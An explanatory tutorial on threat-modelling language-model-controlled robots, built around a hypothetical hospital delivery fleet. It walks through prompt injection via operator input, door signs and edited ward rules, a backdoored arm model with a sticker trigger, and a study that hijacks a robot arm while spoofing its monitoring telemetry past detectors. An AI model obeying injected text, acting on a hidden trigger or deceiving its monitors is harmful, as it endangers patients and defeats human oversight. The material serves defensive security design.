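# Threat-modelling robots controlled by language models

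## What a language-conditioned robot is and what a threat model contains

A language-conditioned robot uses a learned model to interpret instructions in ordinary language and acts on them. For example, a warehouse cart is language-conditioned if it turns the request "bring the blue crate to the loading dock" into a route and a grasp, but not if it only follows a programmed route. The model is usually a large language model or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes two ways of connecting such a model to a robot. SayCan filters the language model's suggestions down to skills the robot can perform, while Code-as-Policies turns the instruction into a program that calls the robot's functions.

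A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, where they could get in, what defences they would face and what could happen if they succeed. It is most useful when engineers write it before they build, while the design is still easy to change. For a chatbot, the worst consequence of an attack is often bad text or leaked data. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) point out in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* that manipulating a robot's model in the same way can contribute to a collision or send the robot into a restricted zone.

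### One command, from speech to wheels

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs 40 delivery robots, each with wheels, one arm and a top speed of 1.2 m/s, roughly walking pace. Staff give a robot its tasks by typing or speaking. Its cameras read door signs, its software retrieves ward rules from the hospital's documents, its planner model runs on a cloud provider's computers, and its updates arrive over the network. This layout is close to the one that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, which has a ground robot, a local server and a language model in a third party's data centre.

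A nurse says, "Take these blood samples to the lab." Speech recognition turns the sound into a line of text. This discards the nurse's voice, and with it any evidence of who spoke, unless another component keeps a record. Meanwhile, a vision model turns the camera images into a scene description, which might list a trolley, two people and a door with the sign "Ward 6". A retrieval step searches the hospital's documents for relevant passages and finds, say, a rule that robots stay out of the east corridor during the afternoon rest hour.

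The robot's software then joins these pieces, along with standing instructions and a list of available skills, into a single prompt and sends it to the planner model. The model returns a plan to pick up the sample rack, drive to laboratory reception and hand the rack over. Software on the robot converts each step into a skill call that the machine can execute, such as `drive_to` with a destination and a speed limit. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, call this conversion the translation module. The controller gateway checks that the laboratory is a permitted destination and that the speed is within bounds, then passes the call to the motion controller, which drives the motors. Cameras and wheel sensors report the outcome, which goes into the next prompt so that the planner model can revise the plan.

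The layers run at very different speeds. If the planner model takes two seconds to answer, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 2.4 m before the answer arrives. So the planner model chooses where to go, and faster, lower-level software has to react to a person who steps out of a doorway.

### The last stretch as a ROS 2 message

The delivery robot's programs exchange data through ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, which is a set of libraries and tools for passing messages rather than an operating system. Each running program is a node, and the nodes and their connections make up the ROS graph. ROS 2's *Basic Concepts* describes the mechanism as strongly typed, anonymous publish/subscribe, and both the typing and the anonymity matter for security.

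By convention, velocity commands are sent on `/cmd_vel`, a topic (a named channel). A wheeled base needs only two numbers from each message, forward speed and turning rate. If the navigation node publishes 0.8 m/s and 0.2 radians per second, the robot should follow a left-hand arc with a radius of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 m. If its wheels are 0.5 m apart, the motion controller sets the left wheel to 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75 m/s and the right wheel to 0.85 m/s. The next message replaces this one a fraction of a second later.

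"Strongly typed" means the message must have the declared fields in the declared formats. A forward speed of 8 m/s satisfies the type as well as 0.8 m/s does. "Anonymous" means the motion controller subscribes to the topic, not to a particular sender. Any node that joins the graph and publishes a well-formed message on `/cmd_vel` can therefore turn the wheels, unless the builders have set up access control with SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2. A gateway that checks only skill calls won't stop such a message, because the message enters downstream of it.

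Topics suit continuous streams such as velocities and sensor readings. The lecture notes of ENPM605 (2026), a university course on robot programming, distinguish services, which answer a single request, from actions, which are long, interruptible tasks with feedback. Checking whether a drawer is locked fits a service, while `drive_to` fits an action because it takes a while and someone may want to cancel it. The choice affects what the robot does if the connection drops. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019, draft last revised in 2021) recommends behaviours that tolerate lost communication, and contrasts a command to go to a position with a command to set a velocity. A robot sent to a position stops when it arrives, but one with only its last velocity command keeps moving until a timeout or an obstacle stops it.

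Most ROS 2 systems are built on DDS, the Data Distribution Service, an industry standard that several vendors implement. DDS lets nodes discover one another without a central server and carries their messages across the network. The ROS 2 documentation gives eProsima's Fast DDS as the default and lists Zenoh, a different protocol, as a fully supported alternative. A threat model should record which middleware the robot runs, since the network traffic an attacker encounters depends on it.

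### Readable plans and direct actions

The delivery robot's planner model outputs a plan that a person or a program can read before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, often has no such stage. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) define a VLA in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* as a system that takes images and language instructions and directly generates control commands. They explicitly exclude models that only select from a set of existing skills. One of their examples, π0, produces chunks of movement at up to 50 Hz, and a person reading that numerical output could not tell that the arm was reaching for the wrong patient's medicine.

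*Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares VLAs with systems that write robot programs. It rates a VLA's weights as opaque and its behaviour as hard to verify before deployment, whereas engineers can inspect a program before it runs and restrict it to approved functions. These ratings are a survey's judgements, not measurements, and the survey also gives a reason not to rely on them too heavily. Whether a program is safe depends on the scene it meets, so checking it in advance is undecidable in general and difficult in practice. Even a readable step, such as "open the drawer", may be wrong.

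The division is also becoming less clear. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, describe VLAs that produce a language subtask or a chain of reasoning before the movement, and systems in which a general-purpose model plans and monitors while VLAs supply the skills. The delivery robot could be built that way, with a planner model that calls `pick_up` and a VLA inside that skill that moves the arm. A gateway would then receive the call but not the reasons for each movement of the gripper. Qin and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, generated commands for a robot's gripper directly, without any task-specific training. It completed 22.48% of 42 simulated tasks on average, while the best of the trained robot policies in the comparison completed 19.34%. It was arguably acting as a VLA under a literal reading of Kawaharazuka and colleagues' definition.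 Systems at this level fail most manipulation tasks even without an attacker, so odd behaviour alone is poor evidence of an attack.

### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a contractor with write access to the ward-rules folder changes the rule about where robots may leave medicines. The *assets*, or things worth protecting, are the medicine and the health of the patient who needs it. Moulard and colleagues sort a robot's assets into privacy, integrity and availability. They place users' physical safety under integrity, along with control of the actuators.

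The contractor is the *attacker*. A useful description of an attacker covers what they can reach and what they know. Nagaraja and colleagues consider people on the local network, compromised outside services, manipulated cameras, someone with tools and long physical access, and users who are malicious or merely unwitting. They also treat the cloud model as untrusted. Huang and colleagues classify attackers by knowledge. White-box attackers have full access to the model and the robot's interfaces, while black-box attackers can only speak or type to the robot. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know which model the robot uses but not how its motor controllers or safety filters work. Huang and colleagues consider this case highly realistic.

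A *trust boundary* is a line where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted or more powerful one. The changed rule crosses such a line when the retrieval step copies it into the prompt. This is the *entry point*, the first boundary at which the contractor's data acts on the robot. Moulard and colleagues use "entry point" more broadly, for any channel between the robot and the world, including sensors, administration tools and physical ports. The narrower sense ties each attack to one location, which helps when deciding where to put a defence.

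Boundaries also exist between components inside the robot. Moulard and colleagues describe a robot that follows people, speeds up when they are far away, and relies on a third-party object tracker. If the tracker falsely reports a distant target, the robot accelerates into the person in front of it, even though no outsider has touched the motor commands.

A *barrier* is anything that blocks or weakens the attack, such as a gateway that lets the medicine drawer open only at an approved handover point. The *consequence* is what happens in the world if every barrier fails, such as medicine being left on a bench in a public corridor. It depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Huang and colleagues note that "move forward" is harmless in an empty room but can be catastrophic next to a person or a drop. A usable entry therefore records where the robot is and what it is carrying.

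The scope of a threat model needs the same care. Nagaraja and colleagues analyse a single robot and exclude training-data poisoning and attacks on the model's supply chain, which is reasonable for a first analysis of one architecture. For a fleet of 40 robots that take updates over a network, the same exclusions would omit some of the attacks that could reach every robot at once.

### STRIDE, with the delivery robot as the example

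Analysts go through a fixed set of threat categories at each boundary so that they don't list only the attacks that come to mind. The most common set is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or component | A visitor orders a delivery with a nurse's stolen login |
| Tampering | Altering data or code without permission | Someone on the network changes the destination in the plan on its way back from the cloud |
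| Repudiation | Denying an action when no reliable record can settle the matter | A drug delivery goes missing and the log cannot show who ordered it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | An eavesdropper collects patients' names from the camera stream |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of false tasks keeps the robot from an urgent blood delivery |
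| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions beyond those granted | A porter's account, which covers linen only, gets the medicine drawer open |

STRIDE's categories overlap. A stolen login is spoofing, but a stolen administrator login soon leads to elevation of privilege as well. STRIDE also has no category for attacks that work through the meaning of a sentence. Nagaraja and colleagues classify prompt injection as tampering, and a robot executing skills beyond its authorised mission as elevation of privilege. They add more detailed catalogues of attacks on networks, machine learning and language-model applications, but conclude that none of these fully covers a robot that combines all three. STRIDE is still useful as a checklist of effects, but the analyst has to identify the mechanism behind each one.

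### Prompt injection and the single stream of text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct when the attacker enters the text as a user, for example at the delivery robot's task screen. It is indirect when the text arrives in material that the model processes on someone else's behalf, such as a ward rule, a door sign or a reply from an outside service. An indirect attacker needs no account on the robot and may never go near it.

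The weakness comes from how language models work. A model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), selects one, appends it and repeats. The nurse's request, the hospital's standing instructions, the ward rule and the words on the door are all part of the sequence x₁, …, xₜ, and no separate term records who wrote which part or what authority that person had. Developers can place markers around the untrusted parts, and training can make a model much less likely to act on anything between them. But the markers are tokens too, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will never do so.

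A similar-looking problem in databases is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation to enforce, and that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. He argues from how the models are built and gives no attack rates, and newer models could still resist far more attempts than older ones. But if he is right, no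 model can be guaranteed to resist every attempt, and a robot that can open a medicine drawer needs that guarantee from something other than the model.

David C relies on ordinary, deterministic software to limit what the model's output can do. He wants designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. The list of skills in the delivery robot's prompt therefore also gives a first estimate of the possible damage. An attacker could make the robot drive, pick up and hand over items, and open drawers, as far as the gateway allows.

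## Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

A list of the robot's skills shows how much damage an attacker could do, but not how the attacker would reach those skills. Engineers usually work that out with a data-flow diagram, which shows where a system's data comes from, which programs handle it and where it goes. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues about Microsoft's approach, uses five symbols. A circle is a process (a running program), two parallel lines are a data store, a one-way arrow is a data flow, a rectangle is an interactor (a person or system outside the one being analysed), and a dotted line is a trust boundary.

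### The procedure in order

The team first defines the scope by writing down what the system is for, who uses it and which parts the analysis leaves out. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends describing typical uses step by step and asking what would happen in the real world if the protections failed. The delivery robot carries blood samples from Ward 6 to the laboratory, but a technician also installs new software on it overnight, and a team that thinks only about deliveries will miss that use. Hernan and colleagues describe a similar omission in an office system that puts sales figures into a database. The customer never mentioned anyone reading the database, so a designer might call the readers out of scope, although anyone who can read the figures can also leak them.

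Next, the team lists the assets and the possible attackers. It should record each attacker's knowledge and access separately, because a visitor who knows nothing about language models can tape a notice to a door, while an engineer at the cloud provider may know the model thoroughly but have no way into the ward. Moulard and colleagues sort the people and systems around a robot by whether they are physically next to it, whether they are human, and whether they are power users, who build, debug or deploy its software. Nagaraja and colleagues define six classes of attacker by ability. For example, someone on the local network can alter messages or record them and resend them later, and someone with long physical access can insert a device between a camera and the robot's computer. One attacker may combine several of these abilities. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu,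 Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a system-level attacker, who can reach ROS topics, credentials, cloud interfaces or messages between robots.

The next step is to draw the diagram. The delivery robot's processes include speech recognition, the vision model, the retrieval step, the prompt-building software, the translation module, the controller gateway and the motion controller. Its stores include the ward rules, the skill list, the passwords and keys, and the logs. Hernan and colleagues offer rules of thumb for checking such a diagram, including that every store needs a writer and a reader, and that data can't get from a person to a disk without a program in between. For the ward rules, that means drawing the contractor and the document editor as well as the folder. Similar elements can share a symbol if they use the same technology and sit inside the same boundary, as the robot's cameras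 do.

Microsoft also recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. In separate guidance on AI systems, Microsoft says the team has to understand how the system assembles its prompts, memory and context. The prompt-building software should therefore have its own circle, with a separate arrow from each source.

The team draws a boundary wherever the level of trust changes, for example between a public and a private network or between two programs on one computer. Hernan and colleagues treat everything on the far side as an interactor that may send anything, not just what the official software would send. Three boundaries are a sensible start for the delivery robot, with the cloud model outside all of them. One surrounds the hospital's servers, which hold the ward rules and staff accounts. Another surrounds the robot's main computer. The third, inside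 the robot, separates the gateway, the motion controller and the safety controller from the software that handles language and images.

Finally, the team asks the STRIDE questions at each crossing. In the scheme Nagaraja and colleagues use, all six categories apply to a process, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside entity, and only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow. The link between the robot and its cloud model has one process on the robot, the model as an outside entity, and two data flows, prompts going out and plans coming back. That makes 6 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 14 questions. Some of the answers reveal risks. For example, the prompt may contain a patient's name, and the provider may keep a copy. If the software that reads the model's replies has a flaw, a crafted reply could run code on the robot.

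For each threat, Microsoft suggests recording who the attacker is, what they need beforehand, what they do and what happens to the assets and users. It also warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws, and advises teams to challenge their assumptions, such as that every logged-in user means well. Hernan and colleagues admit that there is no established way to measure how good a threat model is. They also cannot prove that a system built from components that resist spoofing will resist it too.

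### Two boundaries and six crossings

Nagaraja and colleagues apply this method to one ground robot whose planning software runs on a local server. One trust boundary surrounds the server. Inside it are a user interface, a prompt builder, a vision encoder, a program that manages exchanges with the cloud model, and an orchestrator that turns plans into commands. The other boundary surrounds the robot. The operator, the cloud model, a fixed camera, outside information services and the physical surroundings all lie outside both. The analysis covers six crossings:

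| Crossing | What passes | One threat there |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and server | Tasks in, status out | Someone alters the status messages, so the operator doesn't see the robot misbehaving |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts out, plans back | The model returns a well-formed plan with maximum speed in a confined space |
| Fixed camera and server | Video in | A rogue video source takes the camera's place |
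| Outside services, and the server or cloud model | Requests out, information back | A service supplies false map data |
| Server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | An attacker replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | An attacker makes the laser scanner detect obstacles that don't exist |

Nagaraja and colleagues use three catalogues alongside STRIDE: MITRE ATT&CK for networks and computers, MITRE ATLAS for machine learning, and the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications. Assigning each catalogue to a different part of the robot would miss threats, because their analysis finds attacks from all three on the wireless link between server and robot. An attacker could alter commands in transit, distort sensor data so that the vision encoder misclassifies objects, or use the robot's camera to bring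 in text from a sign.

### Following an attack across the diagram

A threat at one boundary crossing may do its damage at another, so Nagaraja and colleagues also trace complete attacks. In the shortest, a malicious operator, or someone who has taken over an operator's account, enters an instruction designed to override the robot's rules. The user interface checks the instruction's format but can't detect its intent. The prompt builder combines the instruction with the session history, the policies and the scene description. The cloud model returns an unsafe plan, such as a route into a restricted area. The orchestrator matches each step to a skill and sends the commands that move the robot.

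This attack works only if the instruction reaches the model, the model produces an unsafe plan and no later check stops it. The architecture has no component that checks the plan independently, so preventing an unsafe plan from being carried out depends on the model refusing to produce it. The delivery robot has a gateway that would reject a destination that isn't on its list, but would allow a trip to the laboratory with the wrong patient's samples, because the laboratory is a permitted destination.

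An attacker without an account can still attack through the fixed camera by placing text in its view. The vision encoder includes that text in the scene description, which goes into the prompt, where the language model may treat the text as an instruction. Because the model reads the vision encoder's output as text, a misleading image can change the robot's whole plan, whereas in a conventional robot it makes the vision software misidentify something. A visitor could try this on the delivery robot if the hospital connected a ceiling camera to it. A similar attack is possible through the robot's own cameras.

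Nagaraja and colleagues derived these attacks from a diagram and have not tested them on a physical robot, so they give no success rates. For the operator attack, they cite experiments in which researchers induced robots to carry out harmful actions. For the camera attack, they cite experiments on models that read images, which is weaker support because the robot must still turn a hijacked answer into motion. Both routes belong on the delivery robot's diagram, although it can't show how often either would succeed.

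### What the narrower scope omits

Nagaraja and colleagues exclude the model's supply chain because they rent the model and control neither its weights nor its training. That reason holds for the delivery robot's planner model, but not for a vision model or a VLA that runs on the robot. The hospital or its supplier chooses, installs and updates those models, and whoever can alter their files can change what the robot sees or how its arm moves.

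An analysis of a single robot misses shared updates as well as the ward rules that all 40 robots read. One altered rule can mislead the whole fleet. If the robots exchange traffic reports, a compromised robot could send the others down the wrong corridor by falsely reporting that the correct one is blocked.

The attackers in the analysis also begin without privileged access. At the hospital, this excludes a system administrator or a technician with the maintenance password. The detailed list of threats does include someone who replaces the robot's firmware during maintenance, but none of the traced attacks begins that way.

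### The first compromised boundary

Most names for attacks describe a method. "Prompt injection", for example, covers text from a user, a sign, a document or another robot, though each source needs different defences. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the earliest boundary at which the attacker can act directly on the system's data and make it untrustworthy. They write an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is that first boundary, M is the mechanism, P is the path through later boundaries and E is the final effect. When the contractor changes a ward rule, B₀ is the retrieved document and M is the false rule. P runs through the prompt, the plan and the skill call, and E is medicine left in a public corridor.

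Liu and colleagues distinguish twelve possible first boundaries, which they call attack surfaces, in five groups:

- Before deployment: the model, its training data and its supply chain.
- Incoming information: user instructions; context and memory, including retrieved documents; readable content in the surroundings, such as signs and screens; raw sensor signals; and the robot's record of the world, including its own position.
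- Decisions: the model's internal reasoning; task plans; and the code, tools and skills that turn plans into actions.
- Infrastructure: middleware, networks and cloud services; and messages between robots.
- Execution: direct control of motion, including the ability to stop or freeze the robot.

Nearly every successful attack on a robot ends in dangerous movement, so assigning attacks to the execution group on that basis alone would make the classification useless for placing defences. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four broader layers: the foundation model, the robot, the supporting ecosystem and the effects on governance. Those layers suit a survey of research, but the first three are too broad to show where a check should go, and governance isn't a place where data enters a robot.

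The finer division is useful when two attacks look alike. Suppose someone tapes a notice to the Ward 6 door, saying that deliveries now go to another room. The vision model reads the words correctly, but the robot goes wrong because it lets the notice change its destination. Liu and colleagues classify this as an attack through readable content. If someone instead shines a light into the camera so that the robot misreads the real sign, the attack enters through the sensor signal. Better image processing or a second sensor may help against the light, but not against the notice, which the robot already reads correctly. A filter for malicious wording may not help either, since the notice could be polite. The remedy is to limit how text on a door can affect the robot's actions.

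The distinction depends on whether the system perceives the content wrongly or perceives it correctly but trusts it too much. A printed pattern that makes the vision model overlook a person therefore counts as a sensor attack, even though the camera photographs the pattern accurately.

The rule also separates a poisoned model from its trigger. Someone might tamper with the training data for the VLA inside `pick_up` so that the arm takes the wrong rack whenever a yellow sticker is in view. The first compromised boundary would be the model's supply chain, and the sticker would be recorded separately as the trigger. Removing the sticker would stop one incident but leave the hidden behaviour in the model. The person who placed the sticker might be an innocent member of staff. Testing the robot on ordinary deliveries probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because attackers design such models to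 perform well until the trigger appears.

Liu and colleagues provide twelve questions for classifying difficult cases, and the first "yes" determines the class. The result doesn't always fit their definition. If a visitor uses a nurse's stolen password to enter a task, the attack is classified as a user instruction at the second question, before the question about credentials, even though the password was compromised first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that classification takes judgement, especially for VLAs that combine perception, reasoning and action. It makes sense for a hospital to record the stolen password and the false task separately, because different people can prevent them.

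### Eight entry points on the delivery robot

The hospital can apply both methods by giving each entry point its own row. The last column shows which of Liu and colleagues' surfaces is closest to that entry point.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What it can influence | Next boundary | Closest surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The cloud provider; anyone who trains or alters the models on the robot | Every plan; with a VLA, the arm's movements as well | From the model's output to the gateway, or to the motion controller if VLA movements bypass the gateway | Model and supply chain |
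| Retrieval | Ward managers and contractors who can edit the documents | Destinations, closed corridors and handover rules | From the prompt to the cloud model | Context and memory |
| Scene text | Anyone who can put up a sign or change a screen on the route | The scene description and, through it, the plan | From the prompt to the cloud model | Readable content in the surroundings |
| ROS 2 graph | Any node that can join; with access control, nodes that have permission to publish | Velocities, sensor readings and status messages | To the motion controller, without passing the gateway | Middleware and network |
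| Operator path | Staff with accounts; anyone the microphone can hear, unless the robot checks the speaker | The task, and the status that staff receive | From the prompt to the cloud model | User instructions |
| Credentials | Administrators who issue them; anyone who can copy or replace them | Whatever the account or key permits | To the operator path, documents, ROS 2 graph or update service | Middleware and cloud services |
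| Controller gateway | Engineers who edit its limits; software that sends it skill calls | Permitted destinations, speeds and drawer openings | To the motion controller | Code, tools and skills |
| Updates | The supplier, its build system and the hospital's update administrators | Software, models and settings on all 40 robots | To the robot's main computer and, if the updates cover it, the gateway | Supply chain |

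Retrieved documents, scene text and operator instructions all pass through the prompt, and the resulting plan must pass the gateway, so one check covers all three entry points. That check does not stop a message sent directly to the motion controller, and an update might remove the check. The table has no row for corrupted sensor signals. A complete threat model needs a separate entry for them because they can mislead the navigation software directly, as well as reach the prompt the way scene text does.

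Four of these entry points (retrieval, credentials, the gateway and updates) don't match any crossing in Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram. For example, the diagram places prompts and policies in a store on the server, but none of its five external entities is an administrator who edits them. The diagram should include one under Hernan and colleagues' rule that every store needs a writer.

### Common drawing errors

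The drawing should show a trust boundary between the model and the gateway wherever the model runs, even if that is on the hospital's own hardware. Hosting the model locally removes some threats. Nagaraja and colleagues note that moving it onto the robot eliminates attacks on the network link that carries the prompts. But a local model still reads door signs and ward rules, and it can follow an instruction hidden in one of them.

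Maintenance access is easy to forget because it plays no part in a normal delivery. Moulard and colleagues include it in their worked example, a small educational robot called the TurtleBot 3. They draw a test engineer who logs in from a laptop, and an update program that regularly checks a server for new software. The diagram also includes the computer that builds the software, because an attacker who compromises the build can get into the robot without touching it. They also list debug ports and USB connections as ways in, and warn that many robots' system images come with a default administrator name and password. For the hospital, the equivalent arrows would start from the supplier's support staff, the technician's laptop and anyone who can reach a robot's ports while it charges.

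Drawing "the robot" as one box hides the messages between its parts. Nagaraja and colleagues do this in their detailed diagram, where sensors, computer and motor controller form a single process. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a false velocity message between two programs on the robot never crosses a line on the diagram. The box can also hide equipment that isn't on the robot. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes flaws, including missing authorisation, in a server that controls mobile hospital robots. A remote attacker could use them to gain full control of the robots' functions. CISA rated the severity at 9.8 out of 10, and the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, repeated the warning in its *ICS Advisory* (2022). A diagram that showed only nurses and a robot would have had no place to record these flaws, because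 it would have left out the server.

Teams also tend to leave out services on the provider's side. A cloud model may consult a search tool or knowledge base while it prepares a plan, and the hospital's software may receive only the finished plan. Microsoft counts plugins and external interfaces among the entry points of an AI system. Nagaraja and colleagues include these services even though the model's exchange with them never directly crosses either of the boundaries in their paper. The delivery robot's diagram should show them as separate external entities, with arrows to and from the model.

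Even a careful team may draw the system as its documents describe it rather than as it runs. SC Media reports that the flaws in the Aethon server came to light after a researcher at the security company Cynerio noticed unusual network traffic in a hospital that seemed related to the lift and door sensors. The traffic led the researcher to a connection between the lift and a server. A simple way to find similar gaps is to record the delivery robot's network traffic for a day and match every connection to an arrow on the diagram. If the laboratory is on another floor, one of those connections will probably be the robot calling a lift, a step that was not in the nurse's request.

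## Authentic messages, authorised instructions and safe motion

Suppose the hospital encrypts the robot's connection to the lift, so that nobody else can call the lift in the robot's name. The robot might still call it because its map is wrong, because someone without permission sent it upstairs, or just as porters are wheeling a bed out. Encryption deals with only one of the questions that the threat model should ask about every action:

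- *Communication security*: did the message come from its claimed sender, unaltered and not replayed?
- *Truth of content*: does the information match the world?
- *Authority*: may this source order this action?
- *Semantic safety*: is the action acceptable, given its meaning and the circumstances?
- *Physical safety*: will the motion stay within limits that prevent injury and damage?

The answers can differ in almost any combination, as some cases on the delivery robot show.

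| Case | Authentic message? | True? | Authorised? | Acceptable in context? | Safe motion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encrypted laser scan shows an empty corridor where a visitor is standing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A nurse tells the robot to leave sedatives on a table in the children's playroom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone forges a nurse's request to take an empty rack to the laboratory | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
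| A nurse orders a routine delivery, and the plan sets 1.2 m/s in a crowded corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A notice on a door correctly announces that the laboratory has moved | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

For a request, the "True?" column covers the facts it is based on, such as whether the rack is empty, because a request itself cannot be true or false.

The forged request belongs in the threat model even though it does no direct damage. The robot may be away when a ward needs it for an urgent sample, the log names a nurse who ordered nothing, and whoever forged this request can forge a worse one. Checking the sender would stop the forger but wouldn't prevent the problem with the sedatives, because in that case the robot received exactly what the nurse sent.

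Suppose the robot in the crowded corridor takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 0.8 m/s². Its stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, which is 0.36 + 0.90 = 1.26 m at 1.2 m/s and about 0.31 m at 0.5 m/s. If a visitor steps out one metre ahead, the robot stops in time only at the lower speed. A gateway with a fixed limit of 1.2 m/s would allow both speeds.

Semantic and physical safety are harder to separate, because what a robot is carrying affects how it may move. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a filter restricted a robot arm differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water. The paper also cites 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers rules from camera images and keeps a four-legged robot within the resulting boundaries. CORE's remaining failures came from misunderstanding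 the situation or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

False data can do as much harm as false instructions. Liu and colleagues point out that if an attacker forges an object's position, the planner can follow the user's request and still produce the wrong plan. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would miss the forgery. RIPA, one of the attacks in their survey, can reach the planner through false data from LiDAR (a laser scanner), among other routes.

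### False telemetry from a secured robot

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) took control of a real robot arm while its monitoring screen showed the arm doing its assigned job. They consider a robot that carries out a task and a verifier (a person, a monitoring program or another robot) that checks the result. The verifier relies on the robot's telemetry, such as camera images and joint positions, and has no trusted sensor of its own.

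The attacker's code reaches the robot inside a third-party ROS 2 package or container (a ready-made bundle of software) that the owner installs. It runs with the privileges of an ordinary application. The attacker has no administrator rights, SROS2 keys or physical access, and does not change the official ROS 2 files. To see whether this route is plausible, Shen and colleagues collected data on 4,429 ROS-related container images. Images from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million of 74.7 million downloads, or 10.2%. These figures indicate how widely such images are used but do not show that any are malicious.

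The attack changes one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, so that the robot's software loads a malicious library. The library intercepts messages just before ROS 2 publishes them. It replaces the commands to the arm with the attacker's, and the telemetry with data from a simulated arm doing the assigned job. The program that plans the arm's movements also receives the false telemetry, so it keeps planning for the simulated arm while the attacker controls the real one.

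Shen and colleagues ran the attack on a Franka Emika arm with ROS 2 Humble, repeating a pick-and-place task 100 times with SROS2 and 100 times without. They counted an attack as successful only if the arm carried out unauthorised actions while the display continued to show the normal task. Every attack succeeded in both conditions. Messages took less than 3 ms to pass from the publishing call to the DDS layer, compared with 33 ms between joint readings, and none were lost. The paper is inconsistent about the variation in delay, giving it as roughly 2, 3 or 4 ms, but all three figures are small compared with 33 ms.

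They also tested four ways to recognise false telemetry, running the full attack 100 times against each. For comparison, they tried a cruder version that sent the simulator's output without making it resemble a real arm's.

| What the detector checks | Full attack undetected | Cruder version undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Values stay within the normal range | 98% | 97% |
| Reported velocity matches the change in position | 100% | 11% |
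| Small movements of the joints are related as on a real arm | 95% | 5% |
| A model trained on genuine telemetry finds the sequence normal | 87% | 13% |

Three of the detectors would catch most careless attackers. Against the full attack, even the trained model caught only 13%. If these rates held, all four detectors running together would catch between 13% and 20%, depending on how much their detections overlapped. Shen and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, which a hospital with 40 robots would need before using any of these detectors.

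SROS2 worked as designed throughout. It authenticates ROS 2 programs, controls what they may publish and encrypts their messages, but these protections start only when a message enters the DDS communication layer. The library had already changed the message by then, so SROS2 authenticated and encrypted the false reading as legitimate traffic, and the verifier correctly confirmed that it came from the robot.

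The 100% success rate comes from one robot arm doing one task, and it assumes that the attacker's code is already running. The evidence on cameras is more limited because Shen and colleagues forged only an image of the final scene. They consider it impractical to forge several live streams at once. But a delivery robot may send only a final photograph to show that the samples reached reception.

They propose, but don't test, a protected chip at the sensor that signs each measurement as it is taken and adds a counter, so that software on the main computer can't forge or reuse it. The chip would expose false telemetry, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from moving the arm, and if someone shone a light into the camera, it would sign the misleading image. For some deliveries, the hospital's laboratory staff can do a simpler check by scanning the rack's barcode on arrival with a scanner that doesn't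 depend on the robot. To limit the arm's motion, the robot needs a safety controller whose sensor data doesn't pass through the compromised software.

### Signs the robot can read but need not obey

The notice in the table's last case is true, but it has no authority to change a delivery, and neither does the notice on the Ward 6 door. Anyone could have posted it, and the image doesn't show who did. The hospital has to decide who may set destinations, and the robot can't learn that from the wording of a sign.

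Ignoring all signs would be dangerous too. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a "TURN RIGHT" sign, which might direct a vehicle around a roadblock, point to an irrelevant car park or send the vehicle off a cliff. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on image editing and household robot tasks. The models read text well, but often used what they read in fewer than 10% of their decisions. Models with better spatial perception tended to follow malicious signs more than helpful ones.

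Six existing defences made the models ignore too many useful warnings. Chang and colleagues' defence separates reading the scene from deciding what to do. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Chang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the plan moves closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's, which is easier than making a robot carry out that goal.

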